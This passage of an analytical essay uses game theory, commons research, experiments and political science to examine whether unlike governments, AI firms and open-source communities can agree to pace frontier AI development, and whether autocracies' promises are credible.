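# Coordination over AI among governments, companies and communities that differ

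## Who has to coordinate over AI, and in what ways do they differ?

Coordination over artificial intelligence (AI) means that the people and organisations who build, fund or regulate it adjust their actions to each other's to avoid an outcome none of them wants. It includes shared safety standards, rules on dangerous uses, and agreements to hold back. States, companies and volunteer programmers all have a role, and they differ considerably in their goals and in how they make decisions.

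A proposal from 2026 shows how many parties a single agreement can involve. In July of that year, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown outright in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that frontier models, the most capable at a given time, were improving too fast for safety work to keep up, partly because AI systems now help to build their successors. Pacing here means holding development to a speed that safety work can match, whereas racing means developing AI as fast as possible. Under pacing, companies would go on training models, but would take the time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm that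 they are safe.

Amodei's plan starts with a step one company can take alone, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. This is a form of verification, which lets one party check that another is keeping an agreement. Anthropic committed to this step at once. The plan then calls for common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries. For that, Anthropic needs the consent of its competitors and the government, because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree to. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

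*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes what these consents would require. The companies would have to agree on what paced development means, perhaps a threshold for what models can do or a rule on how much computing power goes into new systems. They would also need a way to judge compliance, and the science of verification is young. The US government would have to remove legal barriers and write the agreed limits into law so that no company could defect. In mid-September Leicht saw little prospect of this, since President Trump had shown no interest and Congress seemed unlikely to act in time.

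Two weeks later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that provides for "four layers of controls and auditing". Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legally binding rules, as *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) points out. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead and self-policing.

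By then, Beijing had rejected the idea of a slowdown. China's foreign ministry called Amodei's appeal "fearmongering". In December Gao Wen, who sits on a Chinese national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. The US and Chinese governments do discuss narrower issues. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

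Even if every large company and both governments reached an agreement, it would not include the people who work with open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it behaves. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and alter the model. Open-weight models are closing the gap with the best American ones, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and they put advanced capabilities beyond the control of any one company or government.

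### Four kinds of actor

The actors in this example are democratic states, autocratic states, companies and open-source communities. Anyone who wants an agreement with one of them has to know what it wants, who can agree on its behalf, who can make it keep its promises and how far ahead it plans. An actor's commitment is credible when others have reason to believe it, because breaking it would do the actor more harm than good.

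| Actor | What it wants | Who can say yes | Who can hold it to its word | How far ahead it looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic state | Security, growth, protection of rights; its leaders also want re-election | The executive; for laws and most treaties, the legislature too | Courts, legislature, voters, press | Often to the next election, though laws and agencies last longer |
| Autocratic state | Security, growth, the regime's hold on power | A leader or a small ruling group | Few bodies at home; mainly other states | Possibly decades; far less if the leader fears losing power |
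| Company | Revenue, capital, market share; sometimes a stated mission | Chief executive and board, with an eye to investors | Regulators and courts where a law or contract applies; otherwise staff, customers and investors | Often to the next model or funding round |
| Open-source community | Free access, freedom to study and change the software, reputation | Maintainers, each for their own project | Copyright holders, through the licence | No common horizon |

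These types are rough, and the members of each differ. Among democracies, for example, the United States has mostly left digital technology to the market, while the European Union has regulated it to protect rights. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) draws this contrast from the history of the internet and applies it to AI. The EU passed a binding AI Act with fines, whereas the Biden administration got voluntary promises from seven companies in July 2023. Even a US president who favours a binding deal may be unable to deliver it, because a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

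The Carnegie Endowment describes China's model as state-driven. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, bar chatbots from producing content that touches on the "subversion of state power". But Chinese companies are separate parties from their government. The rules burden them heavily, and officials have relaxed some of the rules to avoid stifling the industry. Relations were much rougher between 2020 and 2023, when Beijing carried out a purge of its technology companies that wiped trillions of dollars off their share value and split Alibaba into six, as Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* recounts. Beijing can therefore compel Chinese firms to follow an agreement it signs, though doing so can harm them, and it may overrule an agreement that only a firm has signed.

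Companies matter because they build nearly all the leading models. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022. Yet most international organisations admit states as members and give companies no seat. Just Security ranks this mismatch as perhaps the greatest obstacle to a global AI agency. Companies also have more complicated aims than profit alone. According to Basu, Anthropic's share-offering prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI put off its own offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", while reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Nvidia's position differs because it sells chips to the other signatories and earns more the faster they build.

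Open-source communities are groups of programmers, researchers and hobbyists who develop software in public and let others reuse it. A project's maintainers decide which changes go into it, so they can accept a safety rule for that project, but nobody can accept one for all projects. Users who dislike a rule can usually copy the code and continue developing it elsewhere. Many open-weight AI models, however, come from companies rather than volunteers, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to The AI Daily Brief, nearly every major technology company signed a letter in the summer of 2026 urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. A company that releases open-weight models has a board that can make promises about its next release, but it cannot recall the copies of models it has already released.

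*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) offers some soft evidence on how such actors behave when they meet. It draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing game in which participants act as governments and AI developers racing towards very powerful systems. Firms in the game tended to stress safety to governments but neglect it internally, and they usually sided with their own country. American elections disrupted long-term strategy, while the players who represented China kept a steadier course. These findings are the recollections of the three people who ran the sessions, and they reflect how participants imagined a Chinese leader or a chief executive would act, which may differ from how real ones would.

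### What counts as a difference

The actors differ in their values, incentives, system of government and time horizon. Values are what an actor regards as good or right in itself, such as privacy or social order. Incentives are what it stands to gain or lose from an outcome. The system of government determines who makes decisions and who can stop or punish those who make them. The equivalent for a company is its board, and for an open-source project its maintainers, along with the rules they work under. The time horizon is how far ahead an actor looks when considering the consequences of its decisions.

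Differences in incentives are easily mistaken for differences in values. Two companies may agree about safety and still want different rules because one leads and the other trails. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted Amodei's point that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but added that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow. A limit on everyone's speed tends to keep the leader ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, applied the same reasoning to states, arguing that China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently second. A democratic China in second place might well object too, because the objection is about China's position in the race.

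Time horizon also depends partly on the system of government, since fixed terms of office shorten how far ahead politicians plan. But a democracy may run a pension system planned over fifty years, and an autocrat who expects a coup may plan only a month ahead.

Having many actors is a separate problem from having different ones. Larger numbers can undermine an agreement even among identical actors. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, traces the mechanism to the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose that racing brings an actor a private gain of 4 and does harm of 12, which falls equally on everyone. If there are two identical actors, one who races bears 6 of the harm and is better off holding back, but if there are four, it bears only 3 and is better off racing.

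Parties also differ in power, and this is separate from their other differences. A company with ten times as many chips as another may have the same values, the same legal system and equally impatient owners. But its consent matters more, because an agreement can survive without the smaller company and probably not without the larger one. Just Security conflates power with incentives when it writes that those with the greatest leverage over AI "have the least interest" in regulating it. Concentrated leverage would by itself make agreement easier, because fewer parties would have to sign, but the incentives of those who hold it make agreement harder.

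### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of the problem. In both, two rivals each decide whether to race or show restraint without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are one rival's payoffs, where higher is better, and the other's follow the same pattern. Only the order and rough spacing of the numbers matter.

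| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It races, the rival restrains | 5 | 2 |
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It restrains, the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. A side that races gets 5 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival also races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.

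The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after a story of hunters who can bring down a stag together but are tempted to go after hares instead. The best response to restraint is restraint, which yields 3 rather than 2, and the best response to racing is racing, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. An actor's best choice depends on the probability p it assigns to its rival holding back. Restraint yields 3p on average and racing yields 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so restraint is better when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing yields 4p + 1 on average, which is more than 3p for any p.

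Axios called the AI slowdown a classic prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, while anyone who slows alone risks defeat. That description fits the assurance game equally well, since restraining alone is the worst result in both. The games differ in whether an actor would rather race ahead of a restrained rival or have both hold back. Dasdan argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma only when the payoffs meet certain conditions.

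The answer depends heavily on how dangerous an actor thinks the technology is. Winning the race may be worth 2 if rushing ahead brings a serious risk of losing control of one's own systems, or 5 if the danger is slight and the lead decisive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that pacing was "in everyone's interest", as a player in an assurance game would. The Speaker of the US House, Mike Johnson, said in September that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China, as Qi (2026) noted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. That remark could fit either game, depending on whether Johnson would want a moratorium that China joined. Statements are weak evidence in any case, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma gains most when the rival holds back and so has every reason to claim to want mutual restraint. Views can also change. Singer thinks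 Beijing's position may well shift as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

The two games call for different remedies. In an assurance game, good verification may be enough, since an actor that can see its rival holding back has no wish to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, an actor certain of its rival's restraint would still race, so something has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 3 on whoever races while the other restrains would reduce that actor's payoff from 5 to 2 and turn the dilemma into the assurance game. The prospect of retaliation in later rounds can sometimes have the same effect. A penalty also requires verification, because nobody can punish a breach that goes unseen. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict AI training, and they make verification central to it because the parties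 don't trust each other.

Both tables assume that the rivals have the same payoffs, but actors that differ may not. For example, one state may fear losing control of AI and have the payoffs of the assurance game, while another sees mainly a chance to lead and has those of the prisoner's dilemma. The second state will race whatever the first does. If the first understands this, it will race too, and each will get a payoff of 1.

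## Is restraint harder among unlike rivals than among similar ones?

Restraint tends to be harder among unlike rivals. An agreement to hold back lasts only if every party prefers it to racing, and the more the parties differ, the more likely it is that one of them would rather race. But differences can also give the parties something to trade, or leave one of them with enough at stake to act alone. Starting with two identical rivals and changing one thing at a time helps separate these effects.

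### Two identical firms

Prompted by the industry's call for pacing, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In the model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety, which stands for technical research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, so the capability of a firm that keeps racing grows faster than safety.

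There is no risk while the more capable firm stays within what safety work can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, may rise as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety work. A pause does not remove the danger at once, because a model that is too capable stays dangerous until safety work catches up.

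A firm with capability A and a rival at capability B earns e^(αA − βB) per unit of time, so its profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

If both pace, they advance at speed g, at the limit of safety, and their profits grow at g(α − β) without risk. With a discount rate of r, this is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) per unit of current profit. If both race, profits grow at the full rate α − β, but a constant hazard λ makes them less certain, which has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Racing is then worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is worth more when λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth from racing. For a hazard that rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.

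An equilibrium in this game has to hold at any level of capability and safety, and the effective hazard determines which equilibria exist.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not pacing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing |

The upper threshold comes from the case where a leading firm's rival will race regardless. The rival's progress will cut the leader's profits either way, so by slowing down the leader gives up growth at the rate α rather than α − β. Racing therefore remains a best response to racing until the hazard reaches (1 − g)α. Above that level, the leader gains by keeping to the pace of safety for a while even if its rival does not.

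At low hazards, both firms earn more when both race, so the problem is not a prisoner's dilemma. Either firm can secure the racing payoff whatever its rival does, so promises and threats can't make them pace. Other people might well want them to slow down, but these firms count a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to society would pace more readily.

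The middle region resembles the assurance game. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and r is 3, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, each firm gets 0.4 if both pace and 0.3448 if both race. Both would be 16 per cent better off pacing, but neither can secure that gain alone. If a firm with a small lead paced until its rival caught up, and the rival kept racing, the firm would get 0.3396, slightly less than if it had raced from the start.

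Even where pacing is an equilibrium, the firms may not reach it from every starting point. To reach it, the leader must wait while the follower races to catch up, and then both pace. If the leader is already far beyond what is safe, it would lose too much growth and face too much danger while waiting, so it keeps racing. Firms that would have paced from the beginning may therefore refuse to slow down later.

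The analysis so far assumes that each firm can always see how capable its rival is. But real companies use models internally before releasing them, and the paper represents this with a lag, L, before a new model becomes visible, earns money or creates risk. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond. In the middle region, with a hazard that never exceeds the upper threshold, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the example's numbers, the longest tolerable lag is about 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. Identical firms that face a modest danger can therefore keep pacing only if they see each other's work almost immediately.

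When the effective hazard is above the upper threshold, pacing can survive any lag. But with a lag, both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every hazard, because when two firms are level, neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by having evaluators from METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, work inside the companies. Amodei's plan starts with the same step.

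### Two firms that differ

In one of the paper's results, the two firms can have different profit functions. They can sustain permanent pacing if and only if it is worth at least as much as racing to each firm, at every level of capability they would reach. They do so by threatening to race forever after any breach. This is a participation condition, meaning that each actor must do at least as well inside an agreement as outside it, so an average gain across the two firms is not enough.

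The following example uses the paper's formulas, but the calculation is new. The hazard is a constant 0.7 whenever capability exceeds safety, g is 0.5, r is 3 and α is 2 for every firm. Only β, the harm a firm suffers from a rival's progress, varies. In the identical pair, β is 0.75 for both firms. In the mixed pair, it is 1 for Firm A and 0.5 for Firm B, so the average is the same.

| Firm | α − β | Hazard needed for pacing | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Gain from pacing |
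|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each identical firm | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.4211 | 0.4082 | 0.013 |
| Firm A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4000 | 0.3704 | 0.030 |
| Firm B | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.4444 | 0.4545 | −0.010 |

At a hazard of 0.7, the identical firms can pace because their threshold is 0.625, but the mixed pair cannot because Firm B's threshold is 0.75. Firm B faces the same danger as Firm A and is no more reckless. It may have customers who can't easily switch to a competitor, so it loses less from Firm A's progress and gains more when the whole industry moves quickly.

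Firm A gains about 0.030 from pacing and Firm B loses about 0.010. If they start with equal profits, Firm A could pay Firm B an amount between the two and leave both better off. The fund attached to the ozone treaty provides side payments like this to poorer countries to make the agreement worth their while. The model includes neither side payments nor anyone to enforce them, so Firm B could accept the payment and still race.

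Paying in instalments would not solve this permanently. While both firms pace, Firm B's profits grow faster than Firm A's, and its temptation to break off grows too. After about 4.3 units of time, Firm B would want more for each further stretch of pacing than that stretch is worth to Firm A. A contract that bound both firms from the start could still work, because the late losses count for little at the outset.

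Smaller differences would leave pacing possible but make it more fragile. Suppose α − β is 1.15 for one firm and 1.35 for the other. Both thresholds, 0.575 and 0.675, are below the hazard of 0.7. But if we apply the lag formula to each firm separately, the pair can tolerate a lag of only 0.034, compared with 0.093 for the identical firms. The firm that gains more from racing sets the limit, so unlike rivals need faster and better verification than similar ones.

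Differences in belief can have the same effect as differences in profit. If one of the two identical firms thought the hazard was 0.5 rather than 0.7, it would prefer racing. Evidence that convinced both firms of the danger would then do more to encourage restraint than a payment would. Firms may also discount the future differently, which matters in this model when the hazard rises with distance from safety.

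### A leader and a laggard

Being ahead or behind also changes what a rival can gain from restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability. In the model, racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent risk of losing control of the technology, a figure based loosely on surveys of experts.

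A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W measures how much the winner takes. Both states lose C if control is lost. Here, the winner takes everything (W = 1), the leading state has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice, and the technological uncertainty, σ, is 0.1. The paper's formulas then give these outcomes when C is 2 and when it is 5.

| Cost of losing control | Two equal states | One state well ahead |
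|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |

When the loss from a catastrophe is set at 2, the gap between the states breaks an agreement that equal states could have kept. If the laggard races while the leader pauses, its chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 per cent, and its expected payoff rises from 0.12 to 0.21 even with the risk of catastrophe. The leader still prefers to pause, because joining the race would make a catastrophe more likely and it has a good chance of winning without racing.

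When the feared loss, C, is 5, the gap makes restraint more secure. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard, knowing this, does better to pause too. Two equal states could still end up racing because neither trusts the other. The gap therefore undermines restraint when the feared loss is moderate but supports it when the loss is very large. This result depends on both states seeing the danger alike, since the model gives them the same C. Roussel and colleagues suggest that unequal beliefs about the danger would change the results, but they did not model that case.

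The two models also differ on whether a laggard's haste is dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from the most capable system, so a laggard adds no danger by racing until it catches up. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger comes from the winner's own lack of care, so a laggard that cuts corners and overtakes the leader can cause the disaster. An agreement that let laggards catch up before slowing down would be sensible under the first model but risky under the second. Which model is more accurate depends on whether the leader's safety methods also work for laggards.

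### Differences that help

Political scientists studied how the number of actors and the differences among them affect cooperation long before the current debate on AI. This is a central question of *Local Commons and Global Interdependence* (Keohane and Ostrom, 1994), which brings together research on states and on villagers who share a resource such as water or pasture. Both have to cooperate without an authority over them.

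Martin (1994) argues in *Heterogeneity, Linkage and Commons Problems* that states may cooperate more readily when they differ in power and in how strongly they care about an issue. They then have something to trade through issue linkage, which joins two subjects in one bargain so that each party gives way on the one it cares about less. If one concession would leave state A worse off by 1 and state B better off by 3, and another would do the reverse, neither state would give way for nothing, but trading the concessions would give each a net gain of 2. If the states were identical and each concession hurt one as much as it helped the other, they would gain nothing from trading.

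Martin adds that the linkage must be credible. If A gives way first, B must not be able to take the benefit and then drop its own part. Martin thinks strict domestic rules for ratifying treaties help make such bargains credible, and international bodies that require more than a simple majority increase the demand for such bargains. Trade among unlike parties therefore depends on some of the same enforcement that the firms in the side-payment example lacked.

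Unequal stakes can help even without a trade. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small, unequal groups are the most likely to provide a collective good, something that benefits every member no matter who pays for it. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson (2002), in *Unequal Irrigators*, call this the Olson effect. Suppose a safety measure costs 6 and brings total benefits of 12. If three actors share the benefits equally, each gets 4 and none will pay for it alone. If one of them gets 8, it will pay the whole cost, even though the others benefit for free.

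This reasoning applies better to safety research than to restraint. A company can pay for research that its competitors then use, but it can't hold back on their behalf. The research may still lead to restraint. In the example of the mixed pair, raising the speed of safety from 0.5 to 0.55 would lower Firm B's threshold from 0.75 to 0.675, below the hazard of 0.7. Pacing would then suit both firms. Firm A would gain about 0.038 by moving from racing to pacing, so it might pay for the research alone, without a contract with Firm B. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, nobody can do this because the speed of safety is fixed.

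The evidence from shared resources is less favourable to unlike groups than Olson's argument suggests. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson reviewed surveys of irrigation systems, where farmers have to limit the water they take and keep the canals in repair. In Tang's survey of 27 systems, farmers kept the rules and maintained the canals well in 89 per cent of systems where their incomes varied little, 75 per cent where they varied moderately and 17 per cent where they varied a great deal. These are correlations from a small set of published cases, and Tang warned against drawing much from them because many other studies did not record incomes. But a survey of more than a hundred systems in Nepal also found that systems delivered water less well where farmers' incomes were very unequal.

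Some surveys found a U-shaped pattern. Among 123 infrastructure projects in northern Pakistan, maintenance worsened as the benefits became more unequal, up to a point, and then improved again. This would make sense if moderate inequality weakens the common interest, while extreme inequality produces an actor rich enough to do the work alone. If so, a world with several strong but unequal AI developers could be worse placed than one with equal developers or a single dominant one.

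Restraint is harder among unlike parties partly because of the rules available to them. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson describe shrimp fishers in Texas who differed in how much they could catch. Setting a separate quota for each fisher was impractical, so the only option was a uniform quota. The best fishers had reason to oppose it because it restricted them the most. The fastest AI developers would object to a single speed limit for the same reason. Hackett (1992), in *Heterogeneity and the Provision of Governance for Common-Pool Resources*, likewise found that differences in the cost of using a resource complicate the division of rights to it. Ostrom thought that users adopt a joint rule more readily if it affects them in similar ways, although *Resolving Common Pool Resource Dilemmas and Heterogeneities Among Resource Users* (1998) points out that users differ almost everywhere.

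Other obstacles in the villages had little to do with wealth. Large herd owners in Mali and Mauritania, who often lived elsewhere, were less interested than small herders in preventing overgrazing. In western Kenya, attendance at school meetings was lower in ethnically diverse areas. The study's explanation is that people find it harder to shame or exclude someone from another group. This suggests that unlike parties may need formal penalties where similar ones could rely on reputation.

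An older model of the AI race, from *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), supports a more hopeful conclusion, but about a different kind of inequality. The model varies which developers compete with each other. Each developer either always takes safety precautions or never does. Skipping them makes a developer faster but may cause a disaster that wipes out its gains. Over many simulated rounds, the strategies that earn more spread through the population.

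If everyone competes with everyone and an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast, unsafe development tends to take over even though the group would be better off safe, provided the probability of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent. Placing the developers on a regular grid, where each competes with four neighbours, hardly changed this. Unsafe behaviour became much less common in networks where a few developers had many connections and most had few, and Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence the whole field through the well-connected minority. However, all the developers faced the same payoffs, so the result concerns unequal influence and gives no reason to think that developers with different aims would find restraint easier.

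### People and language models in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some indication of how people behave once one rival is ahead. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the study. Participants played in pairs as competing technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice one and a half.

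In each round, the two players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or half of that in a tie. But a winner could lose everything. The probability of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

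These rules create a strong temptation to choose Unsafe. At the highest level of risk, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, and two who always chose Unsafe about 7. Yet in a nine-round race against someone who always played Safe, a player who chose Unsafe just once would win the prize with only a 10 per cent risk of losing it, for an expected 99 points.

The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. People chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90 per cent as with 60, and their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. In analyses added later, the researchers found that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice as after a Safe one, and that people who began with Unsafe tended to choose it more often later.

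The effect in the paper's title is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe, being ahead slightly increased the estimated odds of choosing it again. The data therefore support retaliation better than a general fear of falling behind. Both can turn similar rivals into unlike ones, since all the players began with the same position and rules.

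In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. Individual people varied widely, while most models kept to a narrow range of behaviour.

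The models also responded to different things. Claude Sonnet 5's choices, like people's, were easiest to predict from the rival's previous move, whereas GPT-5-nano's depended mostly on the distance between the players. If two such players met, a Safe move meant as a sign of goodwill might influence one and have little effect on the other. Difference could undermine restraint this way even where both sides would benefit from it, but the researchers did not test mixed pairs.

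The models may also have had a limited understanding of the race. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules and found that it recalled them correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the players' new positions correctly only 22 per cent of the time. Instructions to take more or less risk drastically changed the behaviour of several models, in some cases by 98 percentage points. The results are better evidence of how a model responds to a particular prompt than of any lasting attitude to safety.

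Neither experiment compared matched pairs with mixed ones, which would be the most direct test of whether unlike rivals find restraint harder. An experimenter could give both players in some pairs the same payoffs and the players in other pairs different payoffs with the same average, as in the example of Firms A and B, and let half of the mixed pairs make binding payments to each other. If the model is right, the mixed pairs should race more often, except where they can make these payments.

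### What the models leave out

The players in all these games are simple. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms know the hazard and can observe each other's capability exactly, at worst after a fixed delay. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China, but states want security as well as income, and they may expect very different things from a rival's success.

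The main model also has only two players, but a third could matter because the hazard depends on the most capable system anywhere. If two firms hold back and an outsider releases a stronger system, the danger is as great as if one of them had raced. In the experiments, by contrast, each player risked only their own winnings, so their choices reveal little about how people would treat a shared danger.

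Finally, each player in these models is a single decision-maker who lasts for the whole game. A threat to race forever after a breach works because the firm that makes the threat also carries it out. Real governments change at elections or when a ruler falls, and companies replace their chief executives. A successor may not want to keep a promise to hold back, or to carry out the punishment that the other side's restraint depends on.

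## Can democracies and autocracies rely on each other's promises?

Democracies and autocracies can rely on some of each other's promises. Much depends on whether anyone at home can punish a leader for breaking one, and elections are only one way to do that. Senior officials in many autocracies can remove their leader, and democratic leaders can often reverse a policy without anyone else's approval. Two democracies seem to cooperate more easily than a democracy and an autocracy, but this may be partly because serious rivals are seldom both democracies.

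### Why voters can make a promise believable

The classic argument was originally about threats. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon argued that a leader who publicly threatens another state and then backs down loses support at home, or even office. Domestic penalties for going back on a public threat or promise are called audience costs. They give a leader who is only bluffing a reason to stay quiet, so foreign governments have reason to believe the leaders who do make threats. Fearon argued that audience costs are higher in democracies, which would make their threats more believable.

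Other scholars applied the same reasoning to promises. For a leader who has publicly promised restraint, an audience cost works like the penalty in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. A penalty of 3 would again make restraint the better choice against a rival that holds back. With a penalty of 1, racing would still yield 4, compared with 3 for restraint, so the promise would not hold the leader back. If the public had only an even chance of learning about the breach, a penalty of 3 would average 1.5, and racing would again be the better choice.

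Legislatures can also hold a leader to an agreement, since a president usually needs their help to repeal a law. *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment* (2009) applies this to the world trade regime and NATO, using Japan and the United States as examples. Few countries will give such regimes more than token support unless the great powers are credibly committed to them. Domestic constraints can make that commitment credible even when nothing abroad forces a leader to comply. Domestic politics also affects how easily other countries can check whether a state is keeping its word.

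### Autocrats who answer to someone

Jessica Weeks, another political scientist, argued in 2008 that most autocrats have an audience as well. Audience costs work only if people at home can act together against the leader and disapprove of backing down, and if foreign governments can see that the leader is at risk. Party officials or generals can meet these conditions, as voters can.

Soviet officials ousted Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after securing the cooperation of the KGB, which he did not control. Nearly all of them kept their posts afterwards, so they had little to lose from his fall. Argentina's military junta removed three of its own leaders between 1976 and 1983. In a personalist regime, by contrast, the ruler controls the security services and appointments, and officials expect to fall with the ruler. North Korea's Kim Il Sung once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo.

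Weeks tested the argument on armed disputes between 1946 and 1999. A state that believes a threat should be less likely to respond with military action. She estimated how likely such a response was to threats from each kind of regime, allowing for differences in power, distance and the issue at stake.

| Regime that made the threat | Estimated chance of a military response |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | 27% |
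| Single-party state | 27% |
| Monarchy where the ruling family shares power | 27% |
| Military regime | 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

All the figures are approximate. The estimates for military regimes and new democracies are too uncertain to distinguish from the estimate for stable democracies, but the gap between stable democracies and personalist regimes is clearer. Earlier studies found a democratic advantage because they grouped all autocracies together, and the personalist regimes lowered the average.

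A threat that a rival believes is different from a promise that a partner can trust for years. Chyzh (2014), in *Can You Trust a Dictator*, addressed promises more directly by studying which authoritarian regimes sign treaties and comply with them. She also concluded that earlier evidence of a democratic advantage may have come from treating all autocracies as alike, and that the constraints that make governments credible and compliant may not be unique to democracies.

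China is the important case for an AI agreement, and it is hard to classify. It is a single-party state, which would put it level with the democracies in Weeks's estimates. But Xi Jinping has removed many of the checks on his personal power, and in 2018 China abolished term limits for its president. If senior party members can no longer remove Xi, China's promises may be closer to those of a personalist regime. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they can, and that uncertainty itself makes the promises less believable.

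Leaders also have some control over how much their audience constrains them. *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations* (Hyde and Saunders 2020) describes a default level of constraint, generally higher in democracies, that leaders of both types can raise or escape. For example, an autocrat could announce a promise widely so that breaking it would be embarrassing, and a democratic leader could avoid constraint by making a deal quietly or acting by decree. Hyde and Saunders add that raising and escaping constraint are not equally easy or risky, which may explain why autocrats don't constrain themselves more often.

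### Borrowing credibility from a treaty

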